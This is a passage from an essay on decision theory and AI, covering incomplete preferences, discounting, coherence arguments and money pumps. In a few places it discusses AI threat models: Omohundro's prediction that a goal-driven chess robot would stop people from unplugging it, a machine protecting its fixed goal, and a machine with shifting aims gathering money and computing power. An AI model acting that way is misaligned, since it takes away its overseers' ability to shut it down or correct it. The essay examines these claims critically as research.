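implies by transitivity that they prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. They are therefore not indifferent. They have a *preferential gap*, and their preferences are incomplete.

Having to pick something need not give a person complete preferences. Some economists treat preferences as just choices or dispositions to choose, and on that view completeness follows automatically. But most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and someone can reach for the album without having judged it at least as good as the egg. Likewise, a program that must always return an answer can return one option without having judged it at least as good as the other. Seeing which option it returns would not show whether it is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences, but improving each option slightly in turn and running the program again might.

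Some philosophers think that gaps in our preferences reflect the nature of what we value. Joseph Raz considered a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either, since a slight improvement to the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared. If he is right, a person who ranked them would be adding a precision that the careers lack.

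Ruth Chang accepts examples of this kind but thinks the options can be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out her argument about the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. The argument uses an imaginary series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference of one kind could not make two people incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. She calls the relation between the two artists *parity*, and regards it as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

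Caring about different kinds of thing does not by itself create gaps in an agent's preferences. Chang points out in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that no unit measures both justice and mercy, but a state policy of proportionate punishment still does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. An agent with many values might have no gaps, or only a few where the options are closely matched.

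Other philosophers explain the examples without gaps. Some think that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and we do not know which. A person in that position could assign probabilities to the possible rankings and maximise expected utility as usual. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", which has borderline cases that counting hairs would not settle. Włodek Rabinowicz argues that two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. Parity then need not leave gaps in anyone's preferences, since the would-be lawyer could simply prefer law without making a mistake.

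It is easier to argue that a rational agent may have gaps in its preferences than that it must. Preferences with gaps can also be orderly. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a set of utility functions can represent them, with the agent preferring one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. Suppose one function gives the egg 10 and the album 8, another gives the egg 8 and the album 10, and both add 0.01 for a dollar. Both functions rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, but they disagree about whether the album is better than either. No single function captures this agent's preferences, so it is not an expected utility maximiser, but in a straight choice between the egg with a dollar and the egg alone, it would always take the egg with the dollar.

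### Consistency over time

The four axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment. They allow the agent to plan one thing on Monday and do another on Tuesday, even if it has learned nothing in between. The claim that capable machines will carry out long plans therefore requires a further condition, that preferences should not reverse merely because time has passed.

Such reversals can come from *discounting*, which means giving less weight to rewards the later they arrive. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example of people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but who, when the thirtieth day comes, would rather have $100 at once than wait a day for $110. Psychologists and economists often explain this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which

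value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay),

and *k* measures impatience. With *exponential discounting*, by contrast, each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor γ, so that value = amount × γ^delay. The table compares the two, with *k* = 0.2 per day and γ = 0.95.

| Days until the $100 | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 a day later | Exponential: $100 | Exponential: $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
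| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 | 21.46 | 22.43 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 77.38 | 80.86 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 | 100.00 | 104.50 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the larger sum, becomes indifferent when five days remain, and then prefers the smaller one. The exponential discounter never switches, because the ratio of the later reward's value to the earlier one's is 1.1 × γ however many days remain. A less patient agent with γ = 0.9 would prefer the $100 from the beginning.

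A reversal can leave an agent worse off than if it had done nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, imagine an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30. With *k* = 1 per step, the whole plan is worth

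−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, so the agent joins. Once it has done so, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0. The agent goes home, having paid for a membership that it does not use.

An agent that saw this coming could stay away from the gym, or pay for a way to bind itself to the plan, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Either would avoid the waste, but binding itself would leave the agent worse off than if it could keep to the plan freely.

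The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight of a reward depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals. If the weight can also depend on the date, other agents are consistent over time, such as one that cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and about nothing afterwards. An agent that instead looks a fixed number of steps ahead has a horizon that moves as it does, and it can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that considers only the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next one, so it never collects anything.

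The paper notes that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth in this way. This seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly larger reward for waiting. Skalse and Abate report that hyperbolic discounting fits people and other animals better than exponential discounting does. Designers can choose exponential discounting for machines, and commonly do, so a machine need not inherit this human inconsistency from its objective.

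### What the axioms leave open

The axioms don't require goals to be simple. A person who wanted friendship, music, good food and justice could satisfy every axiom, even if the function representing their preferences were too long for anyone to write down.

The axioms also do not require selfishness. The outcomes that an agent ranks can include other people's welfare, so "utility" need not mean the agent's own benefit. Outcomes can even include the agent's own actions, so an agent may rank a world in which it lied below an otherwise identical world in which it did not.

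An agent could also satisfy all four axioms with one set of preferences this year and a different set next year. Exponential discounting does not prevent such a change, because it fixes only how the weight of a reward changes with delay, not what the agent will find rewarding. Whether an agent would try to prevent the change depends on its current goals and its ability to do so.

Finally, consistent goals need not be good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, the theory does not address which desires are appropriate. Bostrom's machine that counts the grains of sand on Boracay could meet the standard as fully as a morally good person could. Some moral commitments even make the standard harder to meet. Anyone who puts avoiding the death of an innocent person above every other consideration, at any odds, violates continuity. Since almost everything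 people do carries some tiny chance of killing someone, that person would have to judge nearly every action by that chance alone.

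## Whether consistency restricts behaviour at all

Step 3 of the argument holds that consistency restricts how an agent can behave, but an observer with enough freedom to describe outcomes can interpret any behaviour as consistent. The axioms restrict preferences, and an observer sees only what an agent does. Before checking any axiom, the observer has to decide what the agent was choosing between. Allais's choosers, for example, violate the axioms if the outcomes are only sums of money, but can be defended as consistent if regret counts as part of the outcome.

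### A utility function for a twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, made this point with a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose an observer knows the robot's whole *policy*, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of the world up to that moment. Write *h* for a history and *a* for an action, and define

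U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The twitching robot scores 1 at every step, or 10 over ten steps. A robot that followed the same policy but stopped once to pick up a coin would score 9. No robot can score more than 10, so the twitching robot maximises this function. Chance makes no difference, because the robot scores 1 at each step whatever happens in the world. We can construct a similar function for a machine that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", or for one that follows a table of random moves.

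This seems to clash with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but Shah points out that most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries. If each action has only one possible result, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and an observer can attribute those to the agent by ranking the history it chose above all the others. The theorem is still useful advice for someone who already has preferences and probabilities, but it gives no reason to think that a given machine has any preferences.

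We can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Omohundro's prediction that his chess robot would stop people from unplugging it depended on the robot's goal of winning games. A robot that only twitches can also maximise expected utility, if its utility function ranks twitching highest. If someone reaches for its plug, its best action is to twitch again. A trader couldn't exploit it either, because it wouldn't pay for anything.

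Shah argues that even an intelligent machine could behave like this, because it could contain an accurate model of the world that had no effect on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, and he does not object in principle to arguments based on what engineers are likely to build. He also expects a machine with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. He rejects only the claim that intelligence alone implies having goals.

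### The last apple

Economists and philosophers knew of the problem long before. Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote one of his examples at length. In this simpler version of the earlier case of the polite guest and the last apple, she takes nothing if the fruit bowl holds one apple but takes one if it holds two.

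The guest can take nothing (*x*), one apple (*y*) or the other apple (*z*). She chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} but *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. No ranking of the three produces both choices, because the first requires *x* above *y* and the second requires *y* above *x*. She also breaks condition alpha, a standard rule that anyone who chooses an option from a set should also choose it from any subset that contains it.

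Describing the outcomes more finely removes the inconsistency. If "an apple, with one left for someone else" has a utility of 2, "nothing" has 1 and "the last apple" has 0, the guest takes the best outcome each time. Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the original outcomes and add a list of forbidden choices, such as taking *y* from {*x*, *y*}, so that the guest picks the best option the list permits. She can then rank an apple above nothing throughout and still decline the last one out of good manners.

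One guest doesn't want the last apple and the other wants it but holds back, but watching them at the fruit bowl would not show which is which. Both repairs can also make too many choices count as consistent. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limit on which norms the list may contain, so any choices at all would fit a list that forbade every option in each set except the one chosen.

Sometimes the set of options is informative. Sen also imagined someone who accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home after learning that the acquaintance is offering cocaine too. The extra option changes the person's view of the host, so tea is no longer the same outcome.

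### Maurice's holiday

John Broome, who defended transitivity in the case of the three cars, showed that fine descriptions can dissolve cycles too. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells his story of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. His cycle disappears if "home" is really two outcomes:

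home (when the alternative was Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (when the alternative was mountaineering).

An observer can remove any cycle of preferences this way. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the observer can split A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C". The nematodes' cycle of three odours would become a consistent ranking of four options. The same would happen to the preferences of Herb, Filipović's fictional investor. Herb buys shares only for the return, yet he chooses Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates certain shares when he sees them beside certain others.

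Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, directed this argument at followers of David Hume who hold that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Many writers on AI take a similar position when they say that a machine could have any goal but would pursue it consistently. Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might pass that test, but Herb's pairings presumably would not. However, the remedy requires judging some preferences to be unreasonable in themselves, and it is hard to see how anyone would make that judgement about a machine whose only goal was to count grains of sand.

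Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, holds that the axioms apply only once the options are described properly, with everything the agent cares about included. Filipović objects that this clears Herb of inconsistency, because Herb does care which shares sit side by side. But the objection seems to rely on two incompatible accounts of what Herb wants. If he cares only about the return, he is inconsistent, because Fiat's return is the same whatever sits beside it. If he also cares about the pairings, he is consistent but wants something besides money. One of these is true of Herb, even if his purchases don't reveal which.

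Describing outcomes more finely also creates a problem. Measuring utilities, as in the earlier example of the concert and the cinema, requires an agent to compare all sorts of gambles, and some of these make no sense when outcomes include the circumstances in which they occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of drinking lemonade in hot weather. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of the theory would require an agent to imagine receiving that outcome in the cold. Similarly, nobody could offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "home when the alternative was Rome". The philosopher James Dreier thinks people can still say what they would prefer in such impossible choices, and that this tests whether their rankings are really transitive. Filipović replies that Herb could pass this test too.

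### When the axioms rule something out

The axioms begin to exclude behaviour once something limits what the agent's utility can depend on. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. Suppose she starts with $1,000, each flight costs $200, and her utility depends only on where she is and how much money she has. Flying out then implies that

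*u*(Paris, $800) > *u*(home, $1,000),

and flying back implies that

*u*(home, $600) > *u*(Paris, $800).

Suppose a traveller leaves home with $1,000, chooses to pay for each leg of a round trip, and returns with $600. If her utility depends only on where she is and how much money she has, transitivity implies that she prefers being at home with $600 to being at home with $1,000, which is inconsistent if she also prefers more money to less. If her utility can depend on the whole trip, her choices are consistent, because she may have valued the trip more than the $400 she spent on it.

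Consistency therefore restricts behaviour only when combined with a claim about what the agent cares about. That claim may be easy to defend for a trading program, because its owners built it to increase an account balance, but it is harder to defend for agents in general. Shah accepts that the axioms become more interesting if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots. People don't, since someone who keeps a promise may care how things came about, even if breaking it would have led to the same final state.

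Another possible limit is simplicity. Writing out the twitching robot's utility function takes as long as writing out its policy, because the function just lists what the robot does. "Win the game" is short, and it helps predict a chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen before. But simplicity isn't enough, since "choose the action that starts with A" is also short, and we wouldn't ordinarily call it a goal. The function probably has to be simple and about the effects of actions.

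*Rational choice* proposes a weaker test, under which someone is rational if every result they could reach through a series of decisions is one they would have chosen directly from all the results available. The traveller fails this test if she would never have chosen to be at home with $600 when she could have been at home with $1,000. The test does not include condition alpha, so refusing the last apple does not by itself make the polite guest irrational. Even this test, whose requirements *Rational choice* calls weak but not empty, depends on someone deciding what counts as a result.

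### Looking inside the agent

Grace thinks Shah's argument proves less than people often take it to. Even if no behaviour is strictly impossible for an expected utility maximiser, some behaviour could still be much more likely than the rest. Forecasting advanced AI requires only probabilities.

She also denies that an agent is consistent just because an observer can describe it that way. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting in their car. The other couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the quarrelling couple will probably drive off once they agree.

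Grace gives the example of a machine assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant likes saying yes to salespeople. But if it actually values memberships and money, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. Grace thinks such waste gives an agent, or its makers, a reason to change the agent.

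Grace and Shah disagree about less than their titles suggest. Grace concedes that the argument may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences, and Shah argued against the idea that intelligence guarantees preferences. Grace also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards consistency is.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that this still does not explain what it would mean for a real agent to be a consistent maximiser. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she explains a preference as a tendency to act in ways that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This explanation still refers to behaviour, and Shah's recipe covers behaviour in every circumstance. In Ngo's view, a better estimate of how likely consistent maximisers are would not explain what it means to be one.

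He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and a real body does fail after enough damage. But an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Another participant replied that a points system would be a great advance if it told doctors which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could help with that, much as utilities help economists, but not with designing organs.

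His objection is weakest for machines programmed with an explicit objective, because an engineer can read the code and see which of the many utility functions that fit the behaviour actually produces it. The objection is much harder to answer for people and language models, because nobody has found a component in them that produces their behaviour by acting as a utility function.

### Four meanings of "coherent"

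Part of the dispute arises because writers use "coherent" for several different properties. At least four appear in this debate:

- *Fit with the axioms.* Given some agreed description of the outcomes, a utility function represents the agent's choices.
- *A simple goal.* A short statement of what the agent tries to bring about explains its behaviour in many situations.
- *A fixed final goal.* The agent is a fixed-goal agent, as defined earlier.
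- *Internal harmony.* The agent's parts do not work against one another.

A thermostat, a person, a company and a chess program have these properties in different combinations.

| | Fit with the axioms | Simple goal | Fixed final goal | Internal harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, with a suitable description | Yes, in ordinary conditions | No reasoning for a goal to govern | Yes, trivially |
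| Person | Often not | No | No | Partly |
| Company | Not reliably | Roughly | No | Varies |
| Chess program | Nearly | Yes | Yes, within the game | Mostly |

Many thermostats switch the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, which looks inconsistent unless you know whether it was already running. The goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" explains the thermostat's behaviour well on most days, but not when someone holds a lit match under the sensor, because the heating then stays off however cold the room gets.

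A company can violate the axioms even if everyone who runs it is consistent. Suppose one director ranks textiles above shipping above hotels, another ranks shipping above hotels above textiles, and a third ranks hotels above textiles above shipping. Majorities of two to one then favour textiles over shipping, shipping over hotels, and hotels over textiles. Grace describes a different failure, in a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its main business. The goal of making a profit may still explain much of what either company does.

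A chess program comes closest to having all four properties. It cannot search every line of play, so some of its moves will not be the best ones for winning. Its parts can also conflict slightly, for instance if a stored list of openings leads to positions that its search rates badly. Its goal is fixed only in the sense that nothing in the program can alter it. The programmers can replace the goal whenever they like, and nothing in the program could prevent this.

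If arguments from exploitation succeed, they support conforming to the axioms. For Omohundro's warning about unplugging to hold, the agent must also have a goal about the outside world that it could not achieve while switched off. Assuming that the agent has a fixed final goal is a stronger assumption still.

### Why a machine would have a fixed goal

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022), in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, asked what justifies that stronger assumption. The essay describes a common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which a "wrapper" with one unchangeable goal controls when the machine uses each of its abilities. If the goal is to make paperclips and the machine also plays chess well, its skill must come from some routine that aims at winning chess games, since "maximise paperclips" gives no help in choosing a move. The same goes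 for planning, proving theorems and working out what other people think. The wrapper adds none of these abilities, so it is not obvious why a capable machine would need one.

People are the obvious counterexample. They plan across many areas of life, and their abilities grew far beyond those of other apes, but their goals change and they often welcome the change. nostalgebraist asks, "Why can't AGI be like me?" The question is about whether goals are fixed, and it would arise even if the machine's preferences were perfectly consistent at every moment. A machine with a fixed goal may protect it, but that doesn't explain how the machine came to have a fixed goal.

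One reply was that people do have fixed utility functions if we define them properly. A nine-year-old boy with no interest in girls will probably feel differently in five years. On this view, his utility function includes the process that will change his tastes, and what he wants today is more like an instrumental goal. But this reply uses Shah's recipe again. If we build every future change into the function, we can call any agent's goal fixed, even that of a person whose aims change at random.

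A better reply is that an agent whose goals keep changing wastes effort. Its example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. If human Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off, both waste effort. Each therefore has a reason to restrain the other, or to agree on a compromise and stick to it. Both would rather settle the matter, even if they disagree about which goals should win. This explains how an agent without a fixed goal might acquire one, but only if the agent objects to what it will later want. Human Alice does, but the nine-year-old may know that his tastes will change and not mind, and many human changes of goal seem more like his.

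The essay's author doubted that agents with fixed goals are more effective. Engineers use powerful optimisation to train neural networks, but they supervise it. When they find that a network has learned the wrong thing, they collect more data and start again. An intelligent machine without a fixed goal might be equally wary of turning itself into a single-minded maximiser, since it could get the goal wrong. Another participant asked whether the machine would still refuse if it had all the time and guarantees it wanted. If not, its caution might only delay the change.

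*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that the pressure towards consistent goals comes from training instead. On this view, any goal other than the one training rewards will eventually distract the machine and lower its score, so enough training should remove that goal. Whether real training works this way depends on the particular method and cannot be settled from the axioms.

A machine could also be dangerous without a fixed goal. Money and computing power are useful for most purposes, so a machine whose aims kept changing might still have reason to gather them for later aims.

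## Whether the threat of exploitation forces consistency

Step 4 of the argument starts from the claim that inconsistent agents end up worse off by their own standards. To test this, suppose an agent cares only about a few definite things, such as its location and its money, so that nobody can explain away its losses by redescribing the outcomes. Whether it loses anything then depends on which axiom it violates.

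A course of action is *dominated* if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leads an agent into a dominated course of action even though it finds each trade acceptable.

### Paying to go round in circles

Omohundro gave the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives around in circles. Suppose that each move costs $100, that the agent starts in Memphis with $1,000, and that it always thinks the next city is worth the fare. It pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, where it has $700 left. After ten moves it is in Chicago with nothing, although it could have stopped there after the first move with $900.

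This agent looks only one move ahead. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) points out that an agent with foresight can avoid exploitation. Suppose it knows it will get just three offers: a free move to Chicago, then a free move to New York, then a move back to Memphis for a fee. It can work backwards from the last offer, a method called *backward induction*. If it moved to New York, it would then pay to return to Memphis. It prefers being in Chicago to being in Memphis and poorer, so it moves to Chicago and stays there.

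A different series of offers also works against this agent. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump in which the exploiter asks for the fee at the start. The agent is in Memphis, and the exploiter makes each later offer only if the agent refuses the previous one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses, it expects to end up in | Choice |
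|---|---|---|---|
| First | Memphis, minus a fee | New York | Accept |
| Second | New York | Chicago | Accept |
| Third | Chicago | Memphis, at no cost | Accept |

The agent reasons from the bottom row up. It would accept Chicago at the third offer, so refusing New York at the second would leave it in Chicago. It prefers New York, so it would accept the second offer, and refusing the first would therefore leave it in New York. It prefers Memphis to New York even after a small fee, so it pays to stay in Memphis, although it could have stayed for free by refusing every offer. Earlier pumps against agents with foresight assumed that an agent would go on trusting its own judgement after making an irrational choice. This one avoids that assumption because the series ends once the agent pays at the first step.

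The agent could protect itself by resolving to refuse every offer, but it would then have to turn down Chicago at the third offer, even though it prefers Chicago to Memphis. An agent that could keep to this plan would be safe only because it had stopped acting on one of the preferences in its cycle. The threat of exploitation is therefore a serious objection to cyclic preferences. But an expected utility maximiser must do more than avoid cycles, and the case for the other requirements is weaker.

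### What the theorems prove

In the same talk, Omohundro said that, by the expected utility theorem, any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation. Many writers on AI safety have since said that "coherence theorems" establish this. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no such theorem exists. The usual argument has two premises, first that these theorems show that agents that are not expected utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and second that sufficiently advanced machines will not pursue such strategies. Thornley rejected the first premise after examining the theorems cited for it.

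Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the most famous of these results, doesn't involve trades, losses or dominated strategies. It implies that no utility function fits the preferences of an agent that violates one of its four axioms. It doesn't establish whether the agent will ever regret this. The same is true of Savage's version, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

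The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only what an agent believes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain. They will think 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1, whatever the weather. One theorem shows that an agent is open to a sure loss of this kind if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Another extends this result to how an agent changes its beliefs when it gets new evidence. Omohundro's driver could have beliefs that pass both tests and still drive in circles, because its preferences are circular.

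The complete class theorem comes closer to supporting the argument. Suppose an agent has to decide what to take on a walk, and scores the results as follows.

| | Dry day | Wet day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Leaky poncho | 5 | 4 |

Taking the poncho is dominated, because the umbrella does better in both kinds of weather. The other two choices are not dominated. Taking nothing maximises expected utility if the probability of rain is below 40 per cent, and taking the umbrella does if it is above. More generally, the theorem states that a policy for responding to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance some chance. But the theorem assumes that the agent can already score every result on one scale, which requires complete and transitive preferences. It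 therefore cannot show that an agent would lose anything by having incomplete preferences.

Money-pump arguments might show that the threat of exploitation forces consistency, but they rest on assumptions that someone can reject, and Thornley thought the argument for completeness fails. Completeness also matters to the other axioms. For instance, Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes it, although his argument against cycles of strict preference does not. An agent could therefore have good reason to avoid such cycles and still have preferential gaps.

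### The egg and the album

Ruth Chang described a money pump against preferential gaps in 1997. Suppose an agent owns the Fabergé egg from the earlier example (A) and has a preferential gap between it and the wedding album (B). A dealer offers to swap the egg for the album. If the agent accepts, the dealer offers to swap back for a dollar, which would leave the agent with the egg and a dollar less (A−). The agent prefers A to A−, but it has a preferential gap between A− and B, so it might accept both swaps. It would then have paid a dollar to get back the egg it started with.

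The agent's preferences don't require it to do so. It could keep the egg at the start, or keep the album after the first swap, without choosing anything it likes less, so the dealer can't count on a profit. The driver with cyclic preferences was worse off, because its preferences required it to pay.

Thornley proposed that an agent should never take something worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule removes even the chance of a loss. Once the agent has traded the egg for the album, it must keep the album rather than trade it for the egg minus a dollar. It doesn't have to decide that the album is better, and if the dealer had begun by offering a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar, it could have taken either.

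The rule would disadvantage an agent if it sometimes made the agent choose an option it liked less. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule would have this effect if B were worse than A, so the rule made the agent take C, but C were worse than B. By transitivity, B and C would then both be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A in the first place.

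Thornley's proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can use backward induction. If the agent didn't know about the later trades, we could blame its loss on ignorance instead of its preferences. The rule doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, because the proof depends on transitivity.

### Whether the past should matter

Gustafsson accepts that Chang's series of trades doesn't force the agent to lose, but he thinks accepting both swaps would still be irrational, because the agent would knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free. He argues that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be. The second swap isn't irrational, because the original egg is no longer available by then and the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar. So the first swap must be the mistake. Whether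 it is a mistake cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, so the agent should refuse it even if it would have kept the album.

Gustafsson calls this caution "precaution". It protects the agent from Chang's trades but exposes it to a longer series of trades. Suppose the agent again starts with the egg and gets each new offer only if it refuses the previous one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses, it may end up with | Choice |
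|---|---|---|---|
| First | Egg, $1 poorer | Egg, $2 poorer, or album | Accept |
| Second | Egg, $2 poorer | Album | Either |
| Third | Album | Egg, or album, $1 poorer | Accept |
| Fourth | Album, $1 poorer | Egg | Either |

At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap between its options and might choose either. At the third, refusing could leave it with the album and a dollar less, which is worse than taking the album now, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album. So it accepts as a precaution. At the second offer, it again has a gap. At the first, refusing could leave it $2 poorer with the same egg, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus a dollar. So it pays the dollar. If it had refused all four offers, it would have kept the egg without paying anything.

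An agent that followed Thornley's rule would have no reason to pay. After refusing the first offer, it would never accept the second, because the egg minus $2 is worse than the egg minus $1, which it has already turned down. It could then accept the album at the third offer, or refuse the third and fourth offers and keep the egg, having paid nothing in either case.

The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether the options an agent has turned down should affect what it does next. Gustafsson assumes that they should not. On his view, an agent offered the album or the egg minus a dollar should consider only those two options and treat the egg it gave up earlier as a sunk cost. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that this amounts to giving agents no memory. That is an overstatement, because an agent could remember the egg and still regard it as irrelevant.

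People usually warn against considering sunk costs because it leads us to choose things we like less, such as sitting through a dull film because we have paid for the ticket. Thornley's rule never has this effect when its assumptions hold, since it only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open. Two agents with the same preferences may act differently because they turned down different things, which might count against the rule as an account of rationality. But the rule makes neither agent worse off, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear in capable machines.

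Other arguments against gaps do not involve trades. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) derives a conflict between gaps in value and general principles about which gambles are better. But it also notes that, given fairly weak assumptions, a ranking of infinite outcomes must either have gaps or have no finite description. A programmer could not write down a ranking that has no finite description, so if those assumptions are right, a machine that had to compare infinite outcomes might have gaps however well it was designed.

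### Whether the gaps close in practice

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that even if gaps are harmless at first, an agent would do better by getting rid of them. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that an agent with gaps need not pursue a dominated strategy, but he changed his mind.

In their example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. Of the other toppings, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. From time to time someone offers to swap their pizza for another, and either of them can veto the swap. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a gap between anchovy and each of those. John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

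Both can gain from a contract in which John stops vetoing exchanges of mushroom for anchovy and David stops vetoing exchanges of anchovy for pepperoni. To keep it fair, they can use random numbers to decide how often each gives way. Suppose that without a contract they would get mushroom 30 per cent of the time, anchovy 30 per cent and pepperoni 40 per cent. A contract that moved ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni would make these figures 20, 30 and 50. They would get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.

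Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and that the process stops only when the system has become a utility maximiser. They don't claim a rigorous proof. Their traders ignore the future when they accept or refuse a pizza but take it into account when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest this could happen if a designer or training process optimised preferences that were themselves short-sighted. The two parties must also expect roughly the same offers, or they might not find a contract that appeals to both.

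Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can avoid such losses even if its preferences remain incomplete. His agent compares whole plans instead of considering each trade on its own. At every stage, it considers the plans still open to it that are acceptable by its own preferences, and picks any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. He proves that an agent that plans this way by backward induction will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The proof requires that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, but it does not require them to be complete. If such an agent could foresee the offers of pizza, it would reject any plan that gave both John and David a worse mix of toppings.

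An agent that follows Thornley's rule might still end up acting as though its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls the "trammelling" concern. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent will always keep the album if the dealer offers the egg minus a dollar, just as if it preferred the album. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The mule's preferences allow it to set off towards either one, and once it starts towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there because it is carrying out that choice.

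This reply does not cover an agent that meets options it had never considered. For such cases, without chance events, Petersen proves that no gaps in the agent's preferences close unless new options appear. Even if they do appear, the number of options the agent cannot compare permanently limits how complete its preferences can become, so some gaps always remain.

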